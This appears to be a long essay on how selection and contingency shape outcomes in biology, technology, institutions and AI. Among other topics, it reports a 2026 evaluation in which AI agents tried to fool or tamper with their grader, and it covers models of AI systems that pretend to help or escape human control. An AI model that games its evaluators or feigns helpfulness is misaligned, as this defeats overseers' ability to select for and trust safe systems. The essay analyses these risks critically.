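In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applies a similar argument to space colonisation. He imagines colonists who settle around a star, build up resources and then launch "seeds" towards more distant stars. Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. If colonists vary enough in what they want and are free to act on it, the lineages at the frontier will eventually be those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

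For example, suppose a new colony can launch one seed at first and this number doubles every ten years. It could launch about 1,000 seeds after 100 years or a million after 200. If one seed in 1,000 survives the journey, waiting 200 years would produce about 1,000 new colonies, and leaving after 100 would produce one. The lineage that waits becomes far more numerous, but the one that leaves early gets further ahead. As long as a lineage at the front has more than one surviving seed per colony, some of its members can launch sooner, with fewer surviving seeds, and overtake the others.

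The race therefore uses up the whole surplus at the very front. Hanson finds that on average only one of all the seeds launched from a colony survives to found another, so although colonies grow greatly around each star, most of the life or machines sent between stars are lost. The colonists left behind would also hurry to rejoin the race, and they might abandon large amounts of useful material because developing it would take too long. A lineage that spent time on anything else would lose its place at the front, though it might live well somewhere behind it.

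Hanson accepts that other assumptions would be reasonable, and his model holds technology fixed and treats stars as identical. Hanson (2008) later argues that behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If a single solar system could send probes directly to every galaxy within reach, selection would have far fewer generations in which to favour haste. Still, the model shows how competition could consume a vast increase in resources without leaving the competitors any richer.

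### Wolves, dogs and AI

Selection among AI systems raises a further problem, because the people it affects may not be among the competitors. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries may weaken safety measures until selection largely determines which AI systems spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish agents, meaning agents that promote their own spread with little regard for humans. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

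Hendrycks gives the example of a company that tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will usually perform better and more firms will copy it. A few careful developers cannot prevent this if others outcompete them. AI generations could also be very short, allowing a great deal of selection within a human lifetime. Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms that support altruism among humans may fail here. That is plausible for kin selection and reciprocity, since an AI system is not our kin and may one day have little need of our help.

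The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions are met whether or not a breeder chooses which animals reproduce, but only blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. AI systems are domesticated too, because humans decide which ones to develop and release. Buyers and regulators can therefore select against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety, because breeders sometimes want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

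Competition between AI developers doesn't have to make their products more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers valued safety and governments regulated it. They admit that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and that its developers understand its workings less well. But plant breeders chose which plants to grow for thousands of years without understanding genes.

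The aviation example works best where customers can recognise a failure and suffer from it. Passengers notice a crash, but an owner may want an AI that deceives regulators on the owner's behalf. Owners may also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer everyone to use the more careful system but gains by using the less careful one. Whether domestication helps therefore depends on what people select for and whether they can detect it.

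Some AI systems already try to defeat the tests that people use to select them. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, much of the activity of about 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Boudry and Friederich argue that such deceptive systems would fit Hendrycks's account only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers selecting against it. This is a fair point about Darwinism, but it isn't very reassuring, because a test that systems can fool will favour the ones that fool it.

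Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no drive to preserve themselves, because their goals come from users' prompts, whereas living things evolved such a drive because they had to stay alive. But if that is how the drive arises, it could also evolve in AI systems that had to keep themselves running and copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich largely accept this. They warn that it would be very dangerous for AI systems to "go feral" and compete for resources without human control over their reproduction. However, they think intelligent systems might then direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

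### When it would pay AI to help people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Helping uses resources that a system could have used to copy itself. If the benefits only make humanity richer, competing AI systems gain as much as the helpers do, and the helpers fall behind.

Lo and Zhao find that repairs could give an advantage to AI systems that help people. Copies of one AI system share software and infrastructure, so a fault or power failure can stop all of them at once. If people then restore mainly the copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. A family of AI systems that helps people grows a little more slowly in normal times but loses less in a disaster. Because growth compounds, one catastrophic loss can cancel many good years, so the families that last need not be those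 with the highest average growth.

In the version of the model where people help only with repairs, selection favours the following share of helpful behaviour:

**f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)**

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and *c* is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses up. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. *k* is the AI's capacity to repair itself, relative to what people can do. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that goes to unhelpful copies, and the third subtracts what the AI can do for itself. Selection favours no helping if the result is below 0, and helping all the time if it is above 1.

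With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these results.

| People's accuracy, *s* | AI self-repair, *k* | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Helping disappears if people's accuracy falls below about 86%, even when the AI cannot repair itself. It also disappears once self-repair reaches about a fifth of human capacity, even if people never make a mistake. Repairs alone therefore provide a weak incentive when failures are rare. People can strengthen the incentive by also paying for help in normal times. If they are 95% accurate and the payment is worth at least 11% of a copy's normal output, it covers the cost of helping, and selection favours helping all the time.

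Both conditions can stop holding. AI systems may come to invest in repairing themselves. In the model, they abruptly stop helping people once a unit of resources provides more protection when spent on self-repair than on helping. Growth in the number of copies can have the same effect on its own if AI systems already have some capacity for self-repair, because more copies must share a fixed human capacity for repairs.

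Accuracy can decline for the same reason that cooperation did in the prisoner's dilemma. Checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the better behaviour that results. People who don't check then do better than those who do, and careful checking dies out. Checking can survive if the people who check receive enough of the benefit themselves, but only once enough people check to affect how AI systems behave. This is also frequency-dependent selection, but here the common type has the advantage. A tax-funded public agency might avoid the problem, though Lo and Zhao do not model one.

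Penalties would not necessarily solve this problem either. In one of their examples, AI systems can help people, ignore them, pretend to help or escape control, and a system that people judge unhelpful is penalised by being able to make fewer copies of itself. Selection favours real helping only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty favours ignoring people, while a larger one favours pretending to help, because people make mistakes and sometimes punish systems that helped.

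Even if selection preserves some helping, it may not preserve enough for humans to survive. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of coupled human and AI populations, the outcome depended on whether human numbers or AI influence grew faster, and humans came out ahead in 52% of one set of 1,000 runs. But when AI could not recover without people, it could not drive them to extinction, because its numbers collapsed as the human population fell. These figures are not forecasts, because Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for illustration. They also assume that unhelpful AI activity reduces human population growth and that copies in the same family act independently. If all the copies acted together, the family could not insure itself by having only some of them help.

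### What happens when institutions need people less

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, the state and culture have served people partly because they depended on people to run them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, competition may favour institutions that spend less on human needs, even if no AI system rebels. A government that can fund itself from oil already has less reason to keep its taxpayers content, and the same might be true of one that could tax a largely automated economy.

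*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them used to die out with those communities, which gave people a little protection. AI systems can now produce ideas, choose which ones people see and talk with people about them, so harmful ideas could spread with less human involvement. Sahoo adds that people notice when they lose a job or a vote, but may not notice a change in what they want, because they would judge the change by their new wants.

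This is a reason for concern, but it also applies to many changes that people now welcome. Someone who has come to oppose slavery judges that change by new values too. Telling learning from manipulation would require looking at how the change came about, for example whether people heard opposing arguments and could have rejected the new idea. Sahoo proposes measuring how much culture humans produce, which would show how far AI had replaced them but not whether their values had become worse.

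## How far do selected outcomes depend on chance and starting conditions?

Whether cooperators or defectors won in the games above depended on who met whom, and whether selection favoured helpful AI systems depended on how accurately people judged them. Small differences in conditions could reverse the result. If most contests are like this, a winner's success is weak evidence that it would have won under other conditions. Biologists call this dependence "contingency", but they use the word in several ways.

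An outcome can depend on luck, so that identical contests under identical rules have different winners. It can depend on history, if earlier events made it possible or closed off the alternatives. It can also depend on the selecting environment, so that a variant that always wins under one set of rules always loses under another. A restaurant might fail because its cook fell ill in the opening week, because a rival had already won over the neighbourhood, or because the town began to tax alcohol. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) traces some of the confusion about contingency to Stephen Jay Gould, who made the idea famous but never formally defined it. He used the word both for chance events and for dependence on something else.

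### How often the fitter variant loses

The Australian statistician Patrick Moran published a simple model of luck in 1958. A population has N members, all of one type except for a single newcomer. At each step, one member makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Members of the new type are r times as likely as the others to be the ones that copy themselves. Eventually one type takes over completely, and the chance that it is the newcomer's is

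**(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)**

The reason is that the next change in the newcomers' numbers is always r times as likely to be a gain as a loss, so each extra member of the new type raises the chance of a takeover by 1/r times as much as the one before. If the first member raises the chance by ρ, the second raises it by ρ/r, the third by ρ/r², and so on. The takeover is complete once all N members are of the new type, so these N contributions must add up to 1. Summing the series and solving for ρ gives the formula. If r is 1, the contributions are equal and the chance is 1/N, as *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) also finds.

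| Newcomer's fitness relative to the rest | Chance of takeover, population of 10 | Chance of takeover, population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 5.9% | Almost zero |
| Equal | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% higher | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% higher | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Twice as high | 50% | 50% |

A variant that is 10% fitter than everyone else in a population of 1,000 dies out about 91% of the time. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) makes the general point that even a beneficial mutant may fail to take over.

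The variant is most likely to die out at the start, when a few unlucky steps can remove every copy. Once it has 50 copies, its chance of taking over is above 99%. Luck also matters less if the same variant keeps arising. If it appears on 25 separate occasions, the chance that at least one of them leads to a takeover is about 91%. Common mutations and obvious business ideas arise many times, while an unusual constitution may be tried only once.

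In a small population, luck can also let an inferior variant take over. If ten great powers competed as Moran's model assumes, a form of government 10% less fit than the others would still take over about 6% of the time, compared with about 15% for one 10% fitter.

Outcomes also depend on which members can replace which others. In Moran's model any member can replace any other, but *Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (2011) considers populations in which members can replace only certain others. If one member can spread its type to all the rest but none can replace it, a newcomer equally likely to appear anywhere in a population of N has a chance of exactly 1/N of taking over, however fit it is. For example, if a company has 1,000 offices and its head office issues instructions but never takes advice, a better way of working will eventually spread to every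 office only if it begins at head office. If it is equally likely to begin at any office, its chance of spreading to all of them is one in 1,000, whether it raises output by 1% or doubles it.

### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some point in the distant past and letting it run again. He was writing about the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old that contains many strange animals with no living descendants. He thought no observer at the time could have predicted which lineages would survive. He doubted "that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again", even in a million replays.

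Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he argued that life can take any number of routes but that its "destinations are limited". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar adaptations, such as the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. In *Evolution*, an essay that treats evolution as a predictable science, he adds examples from bacteria and archaea, two groups of microbes that separated very early. Each evolved its own rotating motor for swimming, and they adapted to very hot and very salty places in strikingly similar ways. He suggests that such convergence might help predict what microbes on other planets are like.

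Convergence has limits, though. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, feeds much as a woodpecker does, by digging grubs out of dead wood. Primates have no beaks, so it gnaws through the wood and hooks the grubs with a long, thin finger. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been separated. They also note that it is hard to measure how common convergence is overall.

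Part of this dispute is about how similar two outcomes must be to count as the same. A replay of evolution might reliably produce animals with good eyes, and perhaps some that make tools, without producing humans. Such differences could matter a great deal for the long-run future, because two civilisations might both build fast computers and large spaceships while only one contained anyone who enjoyed being alive.

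### Lenski's twelve populations

Biologists have since run a small-scale version of Gould's experiment, which he thought nobody could carry out. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of every population into fresh broth containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

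The twelve populations have changed in broadly similar ways. All evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness in this broth. Many acquired mutations in the same genes, though rarely the identical mutation. Adaptation can also erase earlier differences. After 2,000 generations, Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each population and moved its descendants to broth with maltose instead of glucose. At first some did far better than others, but after another 1,000 generations their fitness had largely converged.

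The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, a few cells in one population evolved a weak ability to use it. Stronger versions of this ability had appeared by about generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after more than 65,000 generations, although it would have been a great advantage to them.

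Citrate use might have required a single mutation so rare that it had happened only once, in which case it could have arisen in any of the twelve populations at any time. Or it might have required several mutations, with the earlier ones making it more likely to evolve. In 2008, Blount, Lenski and Christina Borland tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from 16 points in the citrate-using population's history and letting them evolve again, thousands of times. If a single rare mutation was enough, early samples should have evolved citrate use as often as late ones.

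Only samples from generation 20,000 onwards again evolved the ability to use citrate. In a separate set of tests, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion more from the first 15,000 generations. Some earlier mutation had made citrate use more likely, though still very rare.

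History matters in this way when the value of one change depends on which others are already present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that later changes would not depend on earlier ones if every mutation had the same effect regardless of what else was in the cell. Biologists often picture this dependence as a landscape in which height represents fitness and selection pushes a population uphill. If there is one hill, every population ends up at the top, but if there are several, a population can finish on a low one because of where it started.

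*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to appear. As Blount and colleagues describe the results, the ability would have been slightly useful to the original bacteria, but mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were then spreading quickly through the population, and any rare citrate users could not compete. The improvements to glucose use then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then the rapid gains on glucose were over, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

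This complicates the argument that competition finds what no planner could. The bacteria did eventually come to use the better food source, but for thousands of generations intense competition over glucose had kept them from doing so. In another of the twelve populations, early fitness was a misleading guide to which lineage would survive. The eventual winners were at first measurably less fit than a rival lineage that later died out. Replays showed that they prevailed because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

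An outcome can depend on history and still be predictable. If nearly every population acquires mutation A, and A makes mutation B useful, B depends on A but will probably appear anyway. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports frequent dependence of this kind in populations that nevertheless evolved in very similar ways.

### Was it history or the daily routine?

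Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich challenged the explanation of the citrate result in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016). They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, in as few as 12 to 100 generations. In their simplest set-up, citrate was the only food, so only bacteria that could use it could grow. In another, they used broth equivalent to Lenski's but moved the bacteria once a week instead of once a day, and even Lenski's original strain evolved citrate use in 63 days. They concluded that the rarity of citrate use in his experiment was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

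Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggest why the weekly routine might matter so much. In Lenski's flasks, the bacteria use up the glucose and then have less than a day in which citrate use would help them. Then 1% of them are moved to a new flask, where they grow on glucose again. The first step towards citrate use may be extra copies of the gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. These copies help only slightly, probably slow growth on glucose, and disappear from about one cell in 100 each generation. A week on citrate gives such cells time to multiply and improve further, whereas a few hours may not.

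Blount and Lenski replied in a blog post that they accept the new data but not the interpretation. Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes much of the post. They had already found that strains with the right earlier mutations could sometimes evolve citrate use within weeks when grown on citrate, and they argue that faster evolution under other conditions does not make the trait less rare under the conditions of their experiment. Minnich and Hovde, two of the challengers, acknowledge in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that citrate use has not evolved in any of Lenski's other populations in the 20 years since it first appeared.

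The two sides mostly describe different kinds of contingency. When the bacteria were moved to a fresh flask every day, their ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations. When they stayed in the same flask for a week or longer, every strain that still had the citrate transporter gene could evolve that ability, so the environment mattered at least as much as history. Something similar may happen when a company cancels any project that has not made money within a year. However many projects the company tries, it will rarely discover one that takes five years to pay off, and its managers may wrongly conclude that such projects do not exist.

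### Technologies and institutions

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur analysed competition between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose that half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each buyer values their favourite at 2 units more than the other, and every existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first each one chooses their favourite. But once one technology has 21 more users than the other, even buyers who prefer the less popular one choose the leader, and the less popular one never gains another user. This takes 441 buyers on average, and A and B are equally likely to win.

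In that example neither technology is better, but a worse one can also win. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. If buyers consider only what a technology is worth now, they will all choose A. After 100 buyers A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with as many buyers. Economists call this dependence on early events path dependence.

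Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that path dependence often does this kind of harm. A favourite example was the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly beaten the faster Dvorak layout only because typists had already learned QWERTY. In 1990 they argued that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor, and that some of it came from tests the layout's inventor had helped run. They also pointed out that the owner of a better technology can profit by getting it through the early stage. In the example above, B's owner could pay the first 20 buyers a total of about 63 units to choose B, and recover the money from later buyers.

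This is a good answer where somebody owns the better product. But nobody owns a moral norm or a voting system, so no one can fund it while it is unpopular and profit from it later. Path dependence may therefore do more harm among institutions than among keyboards. Governments can sometimes overcome it, as Sweden did in 1967 when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, but that required someone to make a deliberate choice for everyone.

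History provides some evidence on how far institutions converge. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used the historical database Seshat to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. A single dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation among the societies. Those that were large for their time and place also tended to have more officials, more elaborate records and more developed forms of money. In a later study, Turchin and colleagues found that advances in agriculture and military technology best predicted increases in complexity, as one would expect if competition between societies drove much of the change.

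The result counts against the idea that institutions are mostly accidents. It is less convincing as a replay of history, because many of these societies copied or conquered one another. The Americas are a better test, since their peoples had been almost completely separated from Eurasia for more than 10,000 years. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found cities, kings, priests, taxes and markets. But the Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without coins and with knotted cords instead of writing.

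Seshat's nine measures also leave out much of what people care about, such as whether a society kept slaves or let people choose whom to marry. Two societies with the same score could differ completely in these respects. It may be that competition reliably favours large states that collect taxes efficiently, while how those states treat their people depends on chance and starting conditions.

### Two markets with opposite winners

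An experiment with AI agents separates the effects of environment and luck unusually clearly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

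In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, there was no fine for errors, but agents were charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote, so an agent had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer. The pressure was about equally strong at first, because the average agent would have lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. A third, neutral condition used no money. Each round, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. They ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

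| | Errors fined | Tokens charged for | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round to last | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round to last | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding agents with surviving descendants, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Luck had little effect on the direction of change. No run of the token market ended with higher accuracy than any run of the market that fined errors. The surviving prompts were also very different: some in the first market told agents to "Double-check your calculations", while one in the second began "You are a silent calculator".

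Language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, so when the token market selected for short answers, it also removed the working that made the answers accurate. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, but in Price equation terms, accuracy covaried negatively with fitness. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and received no information about the payment rules or their own performance.

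Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market that fined errors. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that a model asked to rewrite a prompt tends to make it more careful, whether or not anything selects for care. The fairest test of selection is therefore to compare the final results with the neutral 67% rather than the original 37%. By that comparison, selection still raised accuracy in the market that fined errors and lowered it dramatically in the other. The extra tokens in the market that fined errors might come from rewriting alone. The neutral runs also show the effect of luck, since about two-thirds of the founding agents ended up with no descendants even though none had any advantage.

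The experiment used a single model and a very simple task, and the agents never traded or communicated. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that longer answers to such problems tend to be more accurate. Customers in a real market would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time, but many buyers of services such as legal advice or medical summaries cannot check what they receive and may not notice a gradual decline. A market that charged for both errors and tokens might have produced a result between the two extremes, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing one as a follow-up. The experiment does show that two simple sets of payment rules can reliably produce opposite winners from similar starting populations.

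### If every replay had the same winner

Contingency weakens the claim that whatever wins is the best in general. To support that claim, a winner would have to succeed with different luck, after a different past and under different rules. Eyes come close to meeting this standard, since they have evolved many times in many environments, and tax officials may come close too. A winner that has succeeded only once, in one kind of contest, hasn't been tested in any of these ways.

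But even if every replay had the same winner, that would not make the winner good. Slavery existed in ancient Greece, imperial China, West African kingdoms and the Aztec empire, and the Aztecs cannot have learned it from the others. Its repeated appearance is evidence that it was useful to those who practised it, but not that it was right.

We would have just as poor a reason for rejecting a future that selection produces if we objected only that it depended on early luck and arbitrary rules, because our present values may be accidents too. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that growing wealth may well not have made the abolition of slavery inevitable. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who traces the British campaign to particular people and circumstances. A few Quakers in Pennsylvania and England were among the first to organise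 against slavery, and their cause became a mass movement in Britain only in the 1780s.

Economic interest does not easily explain the British abolitionists' success. The slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending. For decades the navy hunted other countries' slave ships, and Britain pressed other states to give up the trade. Later abolitions were therefore not independent, and they look more like one successful variant spreading than like many populations reaching the same result separately.

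The case is not conclusive. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition succeeded because the West Indian plantations were already in decline, though later historians have disputed the extent of that decline. Opposition to slavery also arose more than once. In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves, although he withdrew the ban within a few years. As in Moran's model, an idea that keeps appearing has more chances to take hold, so another movement might have succeeded if the Quakers had failed. But industrial growth alone would not have guaranteed abolition, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were industrial powers and each used millions of forced labourers.

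If MacAskill is right, people who oppose slavery today do so partly because of events that could have gone differently. Whether this should make them doubt their view is a separate question, and they can still give reasons for it that don't depend on how abolition happened. But the influence of those events would strengthen the case against fixing today's values permanently. It would also give people who oppose slavery a reason not to rely on competition to preserve that view, or to restore it if it were lost.

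## Is letting selection run a value judgement?

When people cannot agree on whose values should shape the future, leaving the matter to competition can look like a neutral way out. Nobody picks the winner, so nobody seems to impose anything on anyone else. Critics answer that this policy rests on values as much as any other. Their criticism combines four claims, and someone could accept some of them without the rest:

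1. Facts about what wins do not support a moral conclusion unless someone adds a moral premise.
2. A person who could intervene and declines to do so has made a choice.
3. Law, property and the use of force help to decide who is fit, so no contest within a society is free of human rules.
4. Calling something a success requires choosing what has to succeed, and over what period.

### What follows from winning

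In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics", the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, said that moral feelings had probably evolved, but that immoral feelings had too. Thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, so knowing how both kinds of feeling evolved gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other. He blamed some of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

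The philosopher G. E. Moore made the point more exactly in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). His main example was Herbert Spencer, who had argued that conduct becomes more evolved as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative, and concluded that it "gains ethical sanction" in the same proportion. Moore replied that Spencer had shown only that such conduct was more evolved, and had apparently not noticed that he still needed to show it was better. Darwin's theory does not show that what is more evolved is better, because the survival of the fittest means only the survival of those fittest to survive. Moore wrote that the fate of Native Americans showed only that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us", and not, as some of his contemporaries thought, that Europeans were a higher race.

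Moore called the underlying error the naturalistic fallacy, a term he applied to any attempt to define "good" as some other property. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But people can sensibly ask whether more evolved conduct is good and disagree about the answer.

The critics' claim does not depend on Moore's theory of definitions. The fact that farmers displaced foragers does not imply that farming was better. That conclusion also needs a premise such as "whatever displaces its rivals is better than they were", which no number of observed contests could establish. Bostrom tests the premise with the plague that kills every mammal. He suspects that few people would openly say the fitter agents deserve the world's resources, but that many feel some deference to the natural order or half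 believe that might makes right. He intends the example to dispel such thoughts, since almost nobody would call the pathogens' victory good.

Narrowing the premise to contests between intelligent beings would exclude the plague, but the obvious reason for doing so is that intelligent life matters more than bacteria, which is a standard other than winning. Even the narrower premise would imply approving of a successful genocide.

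A more careful defender might say that winning is only evidence of goodness. Assadi allows that the two may be related, since the world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution. But he calls fitness and moral desirability "two different properties", and thinks it would be strange to assume that they correlate perfectly without a further moral argument.

Selecting for fitness can lose a great deal of value even if fitness is correlated with goodness. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, whose scores for fitness and goodness follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The fittest future will on average score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for goodness, which is much better than a future picked at random, but the best future will score about 3.2 above it. If each standard deviation multiplies a future's value by ten, the fittest future will typically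 be worth about a fortieth of the best. The figure of 0.5 is invented, and anyone who wanted to measure the real correlation would first have to decide what makes a future good.

### What Moore left standing

Moore recognised that Spencer had a better argument in another chapter, where he said that more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. This supplies a moral premise, that pleasure is good, but Moore showed that the premise does not support Spencer's conclusion. A million people with ten units of happiness each have twice as much total happiness as five million people with one unit each. Someone who values only pleasure should therefore prefer the smaller population, although the larger one contains more life. The same problem arises for anyone who measures a civilisation's success by its number of descendants and justifies this by saying that life is usually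 worth living.

Moore listed three ways to connect evolution with ethics that involve no fallacy:

- Evolution may in fact have led to better things so far. But that is a separate moral judgement, and it does not show that every new feature was an improvement. People would still have to examine the features one by one.
- Being more evolved may be a reliable sign of being better. But to establish this, people would first need to know what is better, and by then they would hardly need the sign.
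- Evolution may show which goals are achievable and how to achieve them. Moore accepted that this could be useful, but called it a "humble, ancillary" role.

Hanson's official position is the last of these, since he advises people to study selection so that they can promote whatever they already value. The effective accelerationists, who speak of following the "will of the universe", are much closer to the view Moore attacked.

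Huxley made a different mistake. He said that goodness is in all respects opposed to the conduct that brings success in the struggle for existence, and that moral progress depends on combating that struggle. But he observed in the same lecture that wolves can hunt in packs only because they do not attack one another during the chase, which is a case of restraint helping animals survive. And if success in the struggle is no evidence that conduct is right, it is no evidence that conduct is wrong either. A person who opposed whatever selection favoured would still be basing their moral judgements on nature.

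### Declining to intervene

Bostrom lists "sit back and let things slide" as one of several possible responses to a forecast that selection will destroy what we value. Choosing not to interfere is also a policy, and people who favour it can reasonably be asked to defend it, just as ministers can when their government could ban a dangerous weapon and decides not to. Hanson reports in *Neo Social Darwinism* that only 10% of respondents in a poll of his followers on X favoured policies that resist Darwinian outcomes. The other 90% may have good reasons, but they have still taken a position.

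The claim applies only to people who can intervene. Stone Age foragers had no way to decide together whether farming should spread, so its spread was not their choice. No government today controls what spreads worldwide, and it would be unfair to blame people for results they could neither change nor foresee. Assadi points out that choosing the future would require extensive knowledge of long-run consequences and much better coordination. Inaction therefore becomes more of a choice as people gain power and knowledge. A world government that could end a contest but kept it going for the discoveries it produced would have chosen the process, though not the winner.

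Some people accept that inaction is a choice but think it is less serious than action. Most people believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. On the same grounds, a person might let a valuable way of life die out rather than use force against its rivals. This view is respectable, but it is a moral one, so it supports the critics' claim that non-intervention needs a moral defence. It is also hard to apply where a state already protects the rivals' property and enforces their contracts, because the state is helping them to grow.

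### How human rules decide who is fit

Huxley said that law and custom have restrained or changed the struggle for existence in every family and state, and that civilised people do their best to end "the survival of the fittest of former days by axe and rope". Police make violent robbers less fit, just as a law against arson makes burning down a rival bakery a poor strategy.

Less conspicuous rules, such as inheritance law, can matter as much. Suppose a family owns 1,000 acres and everyone in it has two children. In a country where the eldest child inherits everything, the estate will still be 1,000 acres after five generations. In a country where the law divides land equally among the children, there will be 32 heirs with about 31 acres each. The difference comes from the inheritance law, and neither law is more natural than the other. A historian who saw only the result might instead conclude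 that great landowners were fit in one country and unfit in the other.

Bostrom objects to describing his taxes and subsidies as help for "the weak and unfit", because how a society is set up partly defines which types are strong. Someone who would win under the present rules is defending one set of rules against another when they complain that new ones would interfere with natural competition.

The American philosopher John Dewey drew a similar lesson in an 1898 essay on Huxley's lecture, also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that people now have to adapt to a society's laws, habits and ideals as well as to climate and disease, so conduct that helps others may be the fittest. Morality then changes what selection favours and need not oppose it. This is a better description than Huxley's, but it does not make a society's demands right, since the person best adapted to a society built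 on slavery may be a slave owner.

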